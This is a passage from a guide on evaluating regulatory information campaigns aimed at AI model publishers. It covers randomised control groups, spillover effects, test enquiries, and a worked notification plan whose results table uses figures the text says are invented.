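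### Comparing people who got the notice with people who did not

A search before and after a campaign shows whether compliance rose, but the campaign may not be the cause. Software may have started marking pictures by default, or a newspaper may have reported a fine. Maass and colleagues could allow for such causes in the German experiment because they sent no message to a randomly chosen control group.

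The comparison becomes less reliable if people in the two groups talk to each other. *Firm Networks and Tax Compliance* (Almunia, Henning and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Uganda in which firms received letters about sales that buyers and sellers had reported differently to the tax authority. Where a letter went out, firms corrected 23.8 per cent of the discrepancies, 14 times the rate in the control group. Sellers made most of the corrections even when only the buyers had received letters, so the buyers had evidently told them. The researchers had planned for this by keeping the treatment and control groups apart in the network of trading firms.

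Advisers can spread the effect too. Boning, Guyton and colleagues (2018), in *Heard it Through the Grapevine*, found that firms visited by US tax officials paid substantially more tax, and that other clients of the same tax preparers paid slightly more. If those clients are in the control group, the visits look less effective than they were. One screenshot of the notice could cause the same problem if Rui's chat server has members in both groups. An authority should therefore assign each team or organisation as a whole to one group, where it can identify them.

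Officials who object to leaving some people uninformed can stagger the campaign so that everyone eventually gets the notice. If compliance rises from 10 to 25 per cent in a region that has received the notice, and from 10 to 18 per cent in a region still waiting for it, the notice probably accounts for 7 points of the first region's 15-point rise. With only two regions, though, a local news story could produce the same gap. Staggering by platform has a similar weakness, because most releasers use Hugging Face and those who choose a smaller site may differ from them in other ways. Choosing at random which accounts get the notice first is safer. Notices about tools that digitally undress people or make child abuse material should go to everyone at once.

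None of these designs reveals hidden compliance by itself. If the duty is to keep records, the authority has to inspect a sample from both groups. Because an inspection also tells people still waiting for the message about the duty, the authority should inspect only once, at the end.

### Test enquiries

An authority can also pose as a member of the public to see how a developer responds. Researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University used this method in 2021 to learn how websites handled requests under European and Californian privacy law. Software picked an address for each site and sent emails that imitated questions from ordinary users. According to MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*, the emails did not mention research or Princeton and asked for a reply within 45 days. Some recipients thought a regulator or a lawsuit was coming.

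The lead researcher, Jonathan Mayer, apologised, stopped the study and wrote to recipients again, telling them to ignore the original emails. The team then deleted all the replies, so the websites' owners had gone to this trouble for nothing. A university ethics board had reviewed the plan beforehand and decided it was not research on human subjects.

A puzzling legal question from a stranger would probably frighten small developers. An authority can usually test the product instead, for example by asking a chatbot whether it is a person. To check that somebody reads misuse reports, it can write to the address on a model's page, say who it is and ask for a one-word reply. People may answer an authority more readily than they would a member of the public, but avoiding alarm is worth that loss of accuracy. These tests only show how a service behaves from outside, not whether its owner keeps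 the records that a rule requires.

### A plan for a notice to 10,000 publishers

Suppose a rule clearly requires 10,000 publishers of image generators to put a software-detectable mark on the pictures on their demonstration pages. An authority wants to tell them so, and a hosting platform has agreed to send the notice and run the tests. Before the notice goes out, the authority should record what will count as success. It should also plan to count pages that disappear separately, because a publisher who deletes a page has neither marked the pictures nor ignored the rule.

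| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Two weeks before | Software makes several pictures on each page and checks them for a mark |
| Day 1 | The platform sends the notice to 8,000 publishers chosen at random, and 2,000 wait |
| Day 14 | The platform counts the messages delivered and opened |
| Day 30 | Publishers in the first group whose pictures still lack a mark get one reminder |
| Day 60 | Software tests every page again, and staff check 67 from each group by hand |
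| Days 61 to 75 | A research firm surveys publishers from both groups |
| Day 76 | The other 2,000 get the notice |
| Month 8 | Software tests every page once more |

The survey comes after the test on day 60 because its questions would alert the publishers who are still waiting. If one person in five replies, getting 370 answers from each group means inviting 1,850 from each, which is nearly everyone in the smaller group. The firm should first ask which rules apply to the publisher's page, then name the marking duty. Adding a made-up rule to the list would show how many people claim to have heard of a rule that doesn't exist. The firm should promise, as Ofcom did, that nobody will use the answers to assess an individual's compliance.

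People who reply will probably be more interested in rules than those who don't. The platform can check this by comparing how many people in each group mark their pictures, and give the authority only the totals so that Rui's account stays anonymous. The hand checks are too few to compare the two groups precisely, but they will show whether the software is missing marks or accepting broken ones.

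The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Measure | Notified | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Received the message | 90% | 0% |
| Had heard of the duty | 60% | 34% |
| Knew that it applied to them | 45% | 25% |
| Marked their pictures | 22% | 10% |

Of the 8,000 publishers the authority wrote to, 1,760 now mark their pictures, but about 800 of them would have done so anyway, so the notice persuaded about 960. If the campaign cost €48,000, that is €50 for each additional publisher who complied. A press officer could truthfully cite the 1,760, or the 7,200 publishers the campaign reached, but neither figure measures the notice's effect. The authority should calculate the effect from all 8,000 publishers, including those who never opened the message, because people who open official messages are probably more careful to begin with.

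With groups of this size, the authority could reliably detect an effect of about 2 points, so a gap of 12 points would be far too large to attribute to chance. In the table, nearly half of the notified publishers know that the duty applies to them, but fewer than a quarter mark their pictures. Spending the next €48,000 on an easier marking tool or some inspections would therefore probably achieve more than another mailing.
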